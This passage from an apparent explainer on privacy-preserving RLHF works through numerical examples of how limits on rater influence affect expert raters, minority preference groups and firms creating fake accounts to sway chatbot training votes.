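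More raters would also help. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) proves that, for large enough datasets, label privacy does not reduce the exponential rate at which its method's error shrinks. Better design may also narrow the gap. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies privacy only when fitting the reward model. The choice of training loss seems to matter less. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) compared three private losses at ε = 0.5 on 10,813 pairs of answers about safety and found similar win rates.

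### Informed raters and minorities

A limit on influence applies to everyone, including people who know more than others. Suppose 1,000 raters choose between two answers to a medical question, and 20 of them are doctors who know which one is right. The other 980 split 510 to 470 in favour of the wrong answer. Even with the doctors' votes, the wrong answer leads 510 to 490, so the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1 picks it 73 per cent of the time.

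The company could count each doctor's vote five times, which would put the right answer ahead by 60. But each doctor could then change a score by 5, so the mechanism would need five times as much randomness to protect her report at the same ε, and the right answer would win only 65 per cent of the time. If the company kept the original amount of randomness, the right answer would win 95 per cent of the time, but each doctor's ε would rise to 0.5. A learner that relies on experts can let good forecasters gain influence over many rounds, but one that relies on raters has to decide in advance whom to trust.

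Some private methods also remove unusual raters. In each training step, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm compares the raters' average effects on the model. It always drops a rater whose effect is close to those of fewer than half of the others in the batch, and always keeps one whose effect is close to those of at least two thirds. This reduces the noise because the remaining raters have similar effects.

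The theory behind the algorithm assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences and differ only by chance. If 10 per cent of them have very different preferences, the algorithm can drop the whole group. If the raters split 60 to 40 into two such groups, it will probably stop training, because it requires high overall agreement. Asking each rater for more comparisons can make this worse, because the algorithm allows less distance between raters as their averages become more precise. Real differences in preference then stand out more clearly from chance.

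The median method has a related problem. It gives a minority no extra weight for caring more, as in the example with 60 and 40 per cent of raters. A method that responded to intensity would help that minority, but it would also reward Dana for exaggerating.

A company can avoid some of these conflicts by letting users choose their own settings. Someone who picks a blunt or tactful chatbot for herself has no reason to lie, and her choice need not affect anyone else's chatbot. This does not work for decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as what the chatbot should refuse to do.

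### Fake accounts

A limit on each account's influence works only as well as the company's checks on who owns the accounts. Suppose "balanced" and "opinionated" are tied, and a firm would earn an extra million dollars if "balanced" won. At ε = 0.1, one vote from the firm raises the probability of that outcome by 0.0125, which is worth $12,500. With 50 fake accounts, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.924, which is worth $424,000, or about $8,500 per account. The firm will therefore create fake accounts unless they are very expensive or the company catches most of them.

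The firm can get around a limit on comparisons per account by opening more accounts. Exactly truthful methods are also vulnerable, since the median method gives 50 accounts 50 votes on every feature, and a rule that follows one random rater gives them 50 chances of being selected.

The company could instead choose an ε low enough to protect against 50 accounts acting together. The exponential mechanism requires an ε of 0.004 to keep their joint effect on any probability at or below 0.05. A behaviour that all 1,000 raters chose would then win only 79 per cent of the time. The company would need about 15,000 raters to give a behaviour with a lead of 10 percentage points odds of 20 to 1 over the runner-up.

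The same setting would also limit 50 real people who share a need, such as blind users who want the chatbot to describe images in more detail. Together they could change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.05. The mechanism receives 50 similar reports in either case, so the company has to find out by other means whether they came from one person or fifty.
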